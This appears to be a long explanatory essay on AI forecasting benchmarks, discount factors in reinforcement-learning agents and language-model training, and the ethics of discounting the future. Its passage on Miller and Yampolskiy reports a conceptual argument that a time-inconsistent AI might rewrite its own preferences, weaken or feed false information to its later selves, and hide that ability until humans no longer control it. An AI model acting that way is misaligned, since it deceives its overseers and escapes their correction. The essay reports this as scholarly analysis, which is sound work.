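AI forecasters have improved very quickly at shorter-range forecasts. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. At that time, the best language models did about as well as the median member of the public and significantly worse than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

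By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had largely closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench takes some questions from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. It then estimates how often chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one if an AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

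This probability, the p-value, was 0.41 for the top-ranked system, from the startup Cassi AI. It was 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually reject the assumption of equal accuracy only when the p-value is below 0.05. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because a test can miss a real difference, so the institute describes parity only as likely.

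The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, two years before the AI models they are compared with. The institute acknowledges that extrapolating from those answers becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It argued that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. It also argued that many of the questions were unlike those decision-makers ask. Finally, it suspected AI systems of copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

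The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined this last objection in *The Copier Line* by comparing 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices that forecasters could see. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did clearly better after a correction for the large number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so access to prices doesn't explain how Cassi's system caught up with them. But with that access, a good score on market questions can depend heavily on other people's forecasts.

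In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a live tournament with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours on it. The humans and AIs competed at the same time, so the comparison doesn't rely on an old human baseline, but the humans were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

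All of these results cover short periods. The Metaculus Cup has a four-month horizon. ForecastBench includes a new system in its main ranking 50 days after submission, so the first scores come from questions that resolve within weeks. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, so their score in the July 2026 comparison covers forecasts of at most two years.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

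A system can win such a tournament without being able to predict the results of its own actions. Most tournament questions are about plain forecasts, P(Y), the probability that Y will happen. An agent choosing whether to do X needs a causal forecast, P(Y | do(X)), which is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. This is different from a conditional forecast, P(Y | X), which is the probability of Y in cases where X happens.

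Suppose the reservoir's operators sometimes release water early to make room for a storm, and usually do so only after a storm warning. Without an early release, a storm has a 30% chance of causing a flood. With one, the chance is 10%. Floods never happen without a storm. The records for 1,000 weeks might look like this:

| Type of week | Weeks | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, early release | 80 | 8 |
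| Storm, no early release | 20 | 6 |
| No storm, early release | 90 | 0 |
| No storm, no early release | 810 | 0 |

The plain forecast is 14 floods in 1,000 weeks, or 1.4%. The conditional forecast is 4.7% (8/170) for weeks with an early release and 0.7% (6/830) for weeks without one. The causal forecast is 1% if the agent releases water early every week, or 10 floods in 1,000 weeks, and 3% if it never does, or 30 floods. Early releases prevent floods, but floods are more common in weeks with early releases because operators make them in 80% of storm weeks and only 10% of other weeks. An agent that took the conditional forecasts as the effects of its actions would therefore keep the gates shut.

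The agent can correct this by comparing storm weeks only with other storm weeks. In November 2026, Scott Alexander described a similar method on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which an AI makes a separate conditional forecast for every combination of the relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

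The method requires the agent to account for every important factor that influences both the action and the outcome, without holding the action's consequences fixed. If the agent compared only weeks with the same water level after the release, it would miss the main way early releases prevent floods, which is by lowering that level.

About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition meant. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute was preparing a better test, with results due in a few months. Later in the month of Alexander's article, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reported Cassi's response that it was confident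 in its conditional forecasts and already sold them to institutions, though sales are weaker evidence of accuracy than published scores would be.

### Replaying history in Freeciv

Researchers usually can't score a causal forecast about world politics, because they never see what would have happened otherwise. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and let both the original and the changed version continue.

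*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave language models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked them to forecast later turns. For the nine models examined most closely, the average error in numerical forecasts was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns ahead as at 30. On yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score rose from 0.205 to 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

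Lee and colleagues also tried two interventions, changing a civilization's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. When told about the change, all nine models gave forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game. The improvements were small, and the researchers present these pilots as demonstrations of the method.

In October 2026, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on a larger scale, using 475 Freeciv worlds and 11 kinds of intervention, such as changing a civilization's treasury or its attitude towards a rival. The researchers compared each altered game with an unaltered one and with a placebo, a game with a trivial or irrelevant change.

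Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but predicted its size poorly. On the researchers' scale, a perfect prediction scores 1 and assuming no effect scores 0. In the main setting, all 11 models scored below zero. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. The models overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real intervention. A system with a manual on the game's rules and past patterns scored 0.13, so knowing more about how the game works seems to help.

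Skill at plain forecasting didn't reliably carry over to predicting effects or giving advice. GLM-5.3 was the best model at plain numerical forecasts but only eighth at predicting the direction of an effect. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had four models advise the same game-playing agent. Kimi K3 was the best plain forecaster of the four, yet with its advice the agent scored 0.66 points lower, on average, than when it reviewed its own plans. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the score by 1.40 and 1.28 points. Four advisers are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result makes sense, because a model can forecast well by extending trends, which doesn't help an agent choose between actions if it expects the same trend after each one.

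Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, so these scores may not apply to real politics. The game is more useful for measuring how much harder causal forecasts are than plain ones, and Alexander sees no obvious reason for that difference to change in the real world.

### Forecasts decades ahead

No AI forecaster has a track record spanning decades, because good ones haven't existed long enough. Testing them on the past is difficult, since a language model asked in 2026 to forecast the years after 1990 was trained on text about those years. Alexander points out that the ideal experiment would use an AI with no knowledge of modern events.

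Some evidence suggests that ordinary tests could miss a serious weakness in long-range forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes or no. In the strategy game Freeciv, more capable models gave better ranges 30 turns ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At 210 turns the correlation was −0.42, so more capable models tended to do worse. They were better at spotting fast growth, but they set the top of their range too high when that growth might end.

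The same thing happened with COVID-19 cases, house prices, hyperinflation and measles. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, but still followed the trend and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high. When Merrill and colleagues turned the Freeciv forecasts into yes-or-no answers, more capable models did better again. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench had only yes-or-no questions. The institute that runs ForecastBench planned to add range questions in autumn 2026.

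Forecasters can also expect too little change. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. Basing forecasts on historical frequencies usually works well, but it can fail badly when the future stops resembling the past, and there is more time for that to happen over 50 years than over four months.

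Tetlock and colleagues projected their forecasters' errors beyond 25 years by fitting curves to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years. On these projections, the nuclear specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after a century, while the border forecasters would stop beating it after just over 50 years. A constant 50% forecast is easy to beat when events are rare. Over 25 years, always predicting no change scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons and 0.23 on borders, where lower is better and a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25.

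It seems reasonable to expect AI forecasters to have some skill over decades on slow changes with well-understood causes. People showed such skill at 25 years, and in Tetlock's data the group that was more accurate early on also lost accuracy more slowly. There is much less reason to expect skill on questions about borders, where even the best human forecasts were only a little better than the base rate. AI may eventually forecast far better than people, or people may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 in favour of the first.

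An agent doesn't always need an accurate forecast of the distant future to choose well, because it only has to compare the results of its options. The reservoir agent could be badly wrong about the town's population in 50 years and still be right that flushing out silt will leave more room for water. An error that affects the forecasts for both options equally cancels out. This helps when the action works through a simple physical process that will probably continue. To predict how the dam will affect a border dispute in 50 years, the agent would need to be good at both long-range and causal forecasting. AI has no track record yet of forecasting over decades, and so far it has been poor at predicting the size of effects.

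## What a discount factor does to an agent's choices

Even if the reservoir agent could forecast silting perfectly 50 years ahead, its discount factor might make the forecast irrelevant to its choices. A γ close to 1 can still reduce the weight of an effect thousands of steps away to almost nothing.

### Why the total is finite, and where the agent can stop

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R_max. The return is then at most

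R_max·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max/(1−γ)

because multiplying the sum in brackets by 1−γ cancels every term except the 1. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 point, no plan can score more than 100 points, even if the dam runs forever. The rewards after the first H steps form the same series with every term multiplied by γᴴ, so together they are worth at most

γᴴ·R_max/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.99, γᴴ falls below 0.01 after 459 steps. If the agent follows the best plan for those 459 steps, it loses at most 1 point compared with the best plan for all time. A discounting agent can therefore stop planning at a fixed horizon and know the most it can lose. That loss is small compared with the greatest possible return, but it may not be small compared with the return the agent can actually get. If no action brings a reward in the first 459 steps, the later rewards it ignores may be all it could have got.

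The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is only 100 steps here. Rewards within it contribute at most 63 of the 100 points, so an agent that stopped planning there could miss up to 37 points.

The shrinking weights also help an agent learn a value function. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, a discount factor below 1 guarantees that the repeated updates of dynamic programming converge to the same answer from any starting point.

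### Fifty years at a daily discount

The table shows what different daily discount factors mean for the reservoir agent. The third column gives the time after which at most 1% of the greatest possible return remains.

| γ per day | Effective horizon | 99% of the greatest possible return | Weight of an effect in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 44 days | 2 × 10⁻⁸³⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 459 days | 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |
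| 0.999 | 2.7 years | 12.6 years | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.9999 | 27 years | 126 years | 0.16 |
| 0.999962 | 72 years | 332 years | 0.50 |

With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loss in 50 years would have to be about 5 × 10⁷⁹ times as large as a loss today to count equally. A computer that works to the usual 16 digits would lose the distant term when adding it to rewards of ordinary size, so the agent would ignore silting in 50 years as if an engineer had set a cut-off. To give that silting half the weight of an effect today, the engineer would need a γ of about 0.999962.

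The discount factor γ applies once per time step, so how much it discounts a distant effect depends on the length of the step. With yearly steps and a γ of 0.99, an effect in 50 years has a weight of 0.61. If an engineer switches the agent from daily to hourly decisions and leaves γ at 0.99, the effective horizon shrinks from 100 days to about four. Keeping the old weights would require an hourly γ of about 0.99958.

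The discount factor γ can determine whether the agent ever flushes silt out of the reservoir. Suppose that flushing loses 1 point a day for six weeks and then gains 0.1 points a day forever, because the reservoir holds more water. Without discounting, 420 days of gains make up for the loss. With γ = 0.99, the discounted loss is about 34 points and the discounted gain is less than 7, so the agent leaves the silt where it is. It flushes only if γ is above about 0.9977.

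### When an agent keeps to its plan

If the agent decides in January to flush the reservoir in June, it should still want to do so in June unless it has learned something new. An agent that meets this condition is time-consistent.

An agent that discounts exponentially, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, does not change its preference between two rewards as they get closer. Suppose it can have 10 points after t days or 15 points a day later. It compares 10·γᵗ with 15·γᵗ⁺¹. Dividing both by γᵗ leaves 10 and 15·γ, so the choice does not depend on t. An agent with γ above two-thirds always waits for the 15 points, and one with a lower γ always takes the 10.

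Suppose the agent gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1+t), a form of *hyperbolic* discounting. If it is offered 10 points today or 15 tomorrow, it values them at 10 and 7.5 and takes the 10. If it is offered 10 points in ten days or 15 in eleven, it values them at 0.91 and 1.25 and plans to wait for the 15. Ten days later, the choice is between 10 today and 15 tomorrow, so it abandons its plan and takes the 10.

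People make similar choices in experiments. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues cite a laboratory finding that people would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks, but prefer the $50 when both payments are three years further away.

Hyperbolic weights can also make truncation harder. If the agent earns 1 point a day forever, weights of 1/(1+t) give a total of about 6.7 points after 459 days and 14.4 after a million, and the total grows without limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) avoids this by raising the denominator to a power greater than 1, which makes the total finite as long as rewards have an upper limit.

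The economist Robert Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind if a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is. His result dates from Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. A more general condition comes from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, who let the agent use a different list of weights at each age. Let d(k,t) be the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

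d(k,t) = α(k)·d(1,t) for every t from k onwards

An agent will keep the same ranking of plans only if its later weights are proportional to its original ones. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the ratio between the weights of two dates changes, there are always two rewards, one on each date, that the agent will rank differently later.

Let w(t) be the weight of a reward t days away. A reward that is t+1 days away today will be t days away tomorrow, so consistency requires w(t) = α·w(t+1) for every t, where α is a constant. This gives Strotz's result that each weight is the same fraction of the one before, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1/α.

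The general condition also allows other patterns, provided the agent ties its weights to fixed dates. An agent that counts every reward in full until the end of 2050 and ignores everything later is time-consistent. So is an agent that discounts hyperbolically but always measures delay from the day it was switched on. An agent that always considers only the next 30 days generally isn't time-consistent, because its window moves.

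Gan and colleagues describe another source of inconsistency, which arises when an agent discounts exponentially but its γ changes over time. For example, an agent might have a choice between 100 points at step 3 and 110 at step 4. At step 0, with γ = 0.95, these are worth 85.7 and 89.6, so it plans to wait for the 110. If γ drops to 0.75 one step later, they are worth 56.3 and 46.4, so it switches to the 100. An engineer who lowers a deployed agent's discount factor could therefore make it abandon plans it has already started.

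### Endless delay

An agent with a moving window can put off a reward forever. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. An agent whose window covers only the current step and the next compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it plans to collect at the next step. When that step comes, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. The next reward is always larger, so it never collects. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.95 waits three steps and collects 4/5, because after that the discount for waiting outweighs the increase in reward.

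The reservoir agent could put off flushing in the same way if each day's delay made the flush slightly more effective. Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter think they rarely fail like this because few games have rewards like this.

They also prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent can't lose much by changing its mind. Its loss, measured with its original weights, is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the successive lists of weights. Inconsistencies caused by rounding errors, or by combining discounting with a distant cut-off, therefore do little harm. For example, an agent that has γ = 0.99, earns at most 1 point per step and always looks 459 steps ahead loses at most about 2 points out of a possible 100. The two-step agent has no such protection, because it gives full weight to a reward at the edge of its window and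 no weight to one just beyond.

### Agents that foresee their change of mind

An agent that knows how its discount weights will change can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, one that chooses that step's action using that step's weights. The agent works out what the later players will do, then chooses its best action given their choices. If no player could do better by changing only its own action, the policy is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*.

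In one example, an agent can take an immediate reward worth 8 under its current discount weights, or continue, in which case the best plan is worth 9. But its weights will change at the next step, and it will then choose a different ending worth only 5 under the current weights. A naive agent continues and ends up with 5, while an agent that foresees the change takes the 8.

An agent that predicts its own later choices also avoids delaying forever. It should wait now if it expects to collect the reward at the next step, and collect now if it expects to wait at the next step. Two policies are therefore stable, one that collects at odd-numbered steps and one that collects at even-numbered steps. Because the agent moves first, it can choose the better policy, under which it waits once and collects 2/3.

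Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such equilibrium exists under their assumptions. But there may be several with different values, and it is unclear how the agent's successive selves would settle on one. They see this as another reason to use time-consistent weights. Finding an equilibrium can also be very hard. Gan and colleagues proved that it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether any equilibrium starts with a given action, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every problem. With a constant discount factor, an agent can compute its best policy in polynomial time.

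An agent may do better by preventing the change of mind. The hyperbolic agent choosing between 10 points in ten days and 15 in eleven foresees that on day ten it will take the 10. Today it values waiting for the 15 by 0.34 points more, so it would give up as much as 0.34 points now to lock in that choice. A reservoir agent might lock in its choice by signing a contract to flush the silt, with a large penalty for cancelling.

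Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider what an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, might do if its preferences were inconsistent over time. They note that economists' usual definition of rationality allows such preferences. The AI would regard its later selves as other agents with partly different aims, and might change its own preferences so that those later selves shared its current aims. If it started by giving a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1+t), it could switch to 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since the change. A reward on a given date would then keep its original weight as the date approached.

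If the AI couldn't or didn't want to rewrite its preferences, it might restrict what its later self could do. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could reduce the later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt its information. The later self might then decide that the old plan was safest, because it would know that its predecessor had been better informed. This would be risky, since a weakened successor could also make bad decisions that the plan didn't anticipate.

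They also give reasons why the AI might not change its preferences, at least for a while. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or it may hide its ability to make them until humans no longer control it. Relativity could also interfere, because a copy of the AI on a fast spacecraft would measure a different amount of elapsed time and so apply different weights.

The argument is conceptual, and it matters only if advanced AI systems have such preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy think that preferences that emerge unpredictably from an AI's code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But the number of inconsistent formulas doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. An agent that doesn't discount at all is also time-consistent.

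### Learning with several discount factors

An agent doesn't have to commit to a single discount factor while it learns. In 2019, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trained one neural network to estimate values for many discount factors at once. They used the estimates to approximate hyperbolic discounting, which works because

1/(1+t) = ∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ

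The hyperbolic weight is the average of the exponential weights over all values of γ between 0 and 1. An agent can therefore learn the value under each exponential discount by the usual methods and average the results.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on which discount factors the agent uses. With ten evenly spaced factors from 0.05 to 0.95, the average weight after 10 steps is 0.087, close to the correct 0.091. After 100 steps, the average is about 17 times too small, because even 0.95 raised to the 100th power is only about 0.006. To weight distant rewards accurately, the agent needs some factors very close to 1.

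Fedus and colleagues also found that learning over several horizons often improved Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent, even when hyperbolic discounting wasn't the aim. Schultheis and colleagues object that the resulting policy doesn't change with time, so it can't reproduce the preference reversals seen in people. In their own method, the agent's values and actions depend on how much time has passed. Its discount weights stay proportional to the original ones, so it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency even though its discount curve is hyperbolic.

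### Discount factors in current systems

Most agents that learn to play games or control robots use a discount factor below 1. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that neural-network agents generally perform more stably with such a factor, even when the task itself has no discount.

Developers usually train language models with γ = 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of training methods, that this is mathematically sound because each response has a limited length. The model typically gets a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer, and with γ = 1 that reward counts the same whether the answer takes 100 tokens (the words or word fragments a model writes) or 10,000. According to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025),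 developers choose this setting so that training doesn't penalize long answers. Much of the older theory assumed discounting and didn't cover such training. Lee and Ryu (2025) began to fill this gap in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*.

A factor slightly below 1 can make a model more concise. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show that if a model succeeds with probability p and its successful answers have an average length of L tokens, its discounted score is approximately

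p·(1 − (1−γ)·(L−1))

when γ is very close to 1. The model then benefits most from being right, and among equally accurate policies it does best with the shortest answers. With a lower γ, brevity can outweigh accuracy. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time in 500 tokens and another 82% of the time in 1,000. At γ = 0.99999 the more accurate policy scores higher, but at γ = 0.9999 the shorter one does.

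Ayoub and colleagues found that discounting shortened one model's answers by 22% and another's by 13% on a set of school mathematics problems, with almost no change in accuracy. They discounted only the reasoning tokens, not the final answer. They chose the discount factor that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training, so the results show what careful tuning can achieve. In a test with a smaller model, heavier discounting could reduce accuracy.

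Developers can discount per turn instead of per token when training agents that use tools over many turns. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the hidden number was higher or lower. Lower discount factors led the model towards binary search, which halves the range with each guess and needs about 5.6 turns. *IterResearch* (2025) trained a research agent with a factor of 0.995 per step, which made its runs 5.7% shorter on average.

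Discounting did much more harm in experiments with longer tasks. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to complete tasks across several apps, such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. Raising γ from 0.95 per turn to 1 increased the share of completed tasks by about 3 percentage points for the smallest model, 10 for the middle one and 13 for the largest. At γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful run receives a credit of 0.63 from the final reward if the run lasts 10 turns, but only 0.14 if it lasts 40. The models trained with this discount learned to use fewer turns and lost the most accuracy on medium and hard tasks, which needed the extra turns. Ma and colleagues call this effect a length tax.

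These results are consistent if the effect of a lower discount factor depends on what the agent gives up to finish sooner. In the guessing game, extra turns are mostly wasted, so a lower factor improves the strategy. In the app tasks, a long run may be the only way to succeed, so a lower factor can hurt performance. An operator who wants the reservoir agent to spend weeks flushing out silt should expect the same problem.

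Training a language model with γ = 1 counts rewards in full, but only up to the end of the episode, which may be the end of a single answer. It therefore doesn't make the model give weight to the distant future. Silting in 50 years doesn't count, as in the one-year reservoir benchmark, unless the final reward takes it into account.

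## Whether later outcomes deserve less weight

Setting γ below 1 makes many problems easier to solve, but that doesn't show later outcomes matter less. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares discounting in biology, economics, psychology and AI, and traces it to three origins. A later reward may never arrive, because the agent dies or the reward spoils. The standard for judging the reward may change, as when prices rise or a population grows. Or the agent may be impatient, which much of economics and psychology assumes without explaining. Of the three, only impatience gives less weight to a later outcome that is certain to arrive and just as large as an earlier one.

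### Hazards, and counting them twice

If an event has a chance h of cancelling a future reward at each step, a discount factor of 1−h weights a reward t steps away by its chance of surviving until then, (1−h)ᵗ. Fedus and colleagues show that discounting this way gives the same expected return under every policy as modelling the hazard explicitly. An engineer can therefore put the hazard in the discount factor or in the world model, but shouldn't put it in both.

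Suppose the reservoir agent's world model already includes a 1% chance each year that an earthquake destroys the dam. This multiplies the expected benefit of extra storage in 50 years by 0.61. If the agent also applies a discount factor of 0.99 a year, it counts the risk twice, as if earthquakes were twice as likely, and the weight falls to 0.37. After 200 years, the correct weight is 0.13 and the double-counted weight is 0.02.

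A discount factor used to account for a hazard also shrinks effects that the hazard doesn't threaten. An earthquake that destroys the dam ends the benefit of extra storage, but if an operator switches the agent off, the silt stays where it is. A world model can specify which effects each event would end, so it is usually a better place than the discount factor to account for a hazard.

Real hazards may also justify only a little discounting. Greaves reports in *Discounting for climate change* that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction from causes unrelated to climate change. At that rate, welfare in 100 years gets 90% of the weight of welfare today, and welfare in 500 years gets 61%. Tannira and Bettencourt note that discount rates based on the risk of death alone would be 10 to 100 times lower than the rates observed in people and animals.

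### Why an uncertain hazard makes the rate fall

An agent rarely knows a hazard exactly. Suppose it considers rates of 1% and 10% a year equally likely. The chance that a reward survives for t years is then

S(t) = ½·e^(−0.01t) + ½·e^(−0.1t)

The constant yearly rate that would have the same effect over t years is −ln S(t)/t, which falls as t grows:

| Years | Chance of survival | Equivalent yearly rate |
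|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.636 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 0.307 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.003 | 1.1% |

The discount rate falls with time because a reward that has lasted a long time probably faces a low hazard. If a reward is still available after 50 years, the probability that the hazard is 10% has dropped from one half to about 1%. An agent that averaged the two rates and discounted at 5.5% would give a reward in 100 years about a forty-fifth of its proper weight.

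Sozou's *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998) uses this effect to explain why people in experiments seem to discount long delays at lower rates than short ones. If the agent's probabilities for the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average survival probability at time t is exactly 1/(1+kt), the hyperbolic formula. The agent's choices are time-consistent if it treats survival so far as evidence of a low hazard, because its later weights then stay proportional to its original ones.

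Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic estimates in a simulation in which an agent chooses one of several paths. The first path gives 1 point after 1 step, the second gives 2 points after 4 steps, the third gives 3 after 9, and so on. At the start of each run, the simulator draws a hazard that the agent can't see. When the agent assumed the right distribution of hazards, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. When the real hazards followed a different distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic estimates had a much smaller advantage, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266. An agent using a well-tuned single factor could also pick the best path despite misjudging the values, so the shape of the discount curve doesn't always affect the choice.

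Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, applied similar averaging to interest rates. Nobody knows what return capital will earn in 300 years. He averaged the discount factors for the possible scenarios, not the rates themselves, and proved that the resulting discount rate for the distant future approaches the lowest rate considered possible.

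Averaging discount factors is easier to justify for hazards than for interest rates. The factors for hazards are survival probabilities, and an agent averages them to calculate an expected value. With interest rates, the result can depend on the date at which an analyst values the project. Greaves describes an objection by the economist Christian Gollier, who averaged the future value of money invested today instead of the present value of money received later. With rates of 1% and 10%, this gives a discount rate of 9.3% over a hundred years instead of 1.7%, and the rate rises with time. Most economists in the debate now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why it holds and under what conditions. British government guidance from 2003 recommended a rate of 2% for effects 126 to 200 years away and 1% for anything later.

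### Growth and the Ramsey formula

Economists also discount later goods because later people may be richer, and an extra $100 helps a rich person less than a poor one. The standard formula, named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, is

r = δ + η·g

- r is the yearly discount rate for goods, or the return that a small investment must earn to be worth the sacrifice.
- δ is the rate of pure time preference, which applies to welfare itself.
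- η is how quickly extra goods lose value as people get richer. When someone's consumption rises by 1%, the benefit of one more unit falls by about η%.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

Suppose δ is zero and consumption grows by 2% a year, compounded continuously. People in a century will then consume about 7.4 times as much as people do now. If η is 1, an extra unit of consumption will benefit them about 1/7.4 as much as it would benefit people now, and if η is 2, only about 1/55 as much.

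The product ηg is a discount rate for goods, not welfare. An extra dollar is less useful to a richer person, but their pain and death are no less bad. The reservoir agent could therefore use ηg to discount the repair bill for a future flood, but not the deaths it causes. If later people are poorer, g is negative and later goods get more weight by the same reasoning.

Much of the disagreement about climate policy comes from the values used in this formula. Stern used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, for a discount rate of 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus used δ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, for a rate of 5%. Damage in 100 years has a weight of 0.25 at Stern's rate and 0.007 at Nordhaus's, a difference of about 37 times. Pure time preference (δ) accounts for only a quarter of the gap between the two rates and ηg accounts for the rest, although pure time preference gets most of the philosophical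 attention.

The usual version of the formula treats everyone alive at the same time as equally rich. This matters because η also measures how much an analyst cares about inequality among contemporaries. Greaves points out that a higher η gives less weight to harm to rich descendants but more to harm to future people who are poorer than those paying to prevent it. The formula also applies only to projects too small to change the growth rate much, so it doesn't cover global climate policy as a whole.

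Growth may even strengthen the case for protecting some goods. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for Posterity*, conclude that it could do so for the natural environment if later generations are richer. A rich society can make more cars far more easily than it can make another wild river, so it may be willing to pay much more for the rivers that remain.

Another argument for discounting goods is that people could invest the money elsewhere. At a return of 5% a year, $1 becomes about $131 in a century. A project that turns $1 into $50 over the same period is worse even for the people it is meant to help, if somebody would otherwise make that investment and leave them the proceeds. If people would otherwise spend the dollar on themselves, the project may still be worthwhile. The argument compares two ways of helping later people and doesn't imply that their welfare counts for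 less.

### The case against pure time preference

In 1928, Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save, using a model that didn't discount later welfare. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019). The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already argued that the date at which someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Derek Parfit and many other philosophers later took the same view.

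The main argument against giving later outcomes less weight is that the date of suffering doesn't seem to affect how much it matters. If two people have equally bad headaches, it would be odd to say that one headache matters less because it happens in a later year.

Discounts compound, so to an agent with a time preference of 5% a year, one death now counts as much as about 39 billion (1.05⁵⁰⁰) deaths in 500 years. The agent would let a billion people die in 500 years to save one person today, even if it were certain about both outcomes. A lower rate only postpones the problem. At 1%, one death now outweighs 144 deaths in 500 years and a billion deaths in about 2,100 years.

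Greaves gives another argument, from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected, so living later seems better. But an agent that discounts welfare at 1% a year would give hers 63% less weight after a 100-year delay, and so would rank the later life as worse.

Deciding how to treat the past is also hard. If the same 1% rate applied to past dates, a death 400 years ago would be more than 50 times as bad as a death today, which seems absurd. If an agent discounts only the future, its judgments change as time passes. Greaves describes Ben, who multiplies the value of future pleasure by 0.4 for each day of delay but gives all past pleasure full weight. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he gives both days full weight and wishes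 he had chosen the two. He could have predicted this regret on Monday, although he never tried to abandon his plan.

### Sacrifice and special obligations

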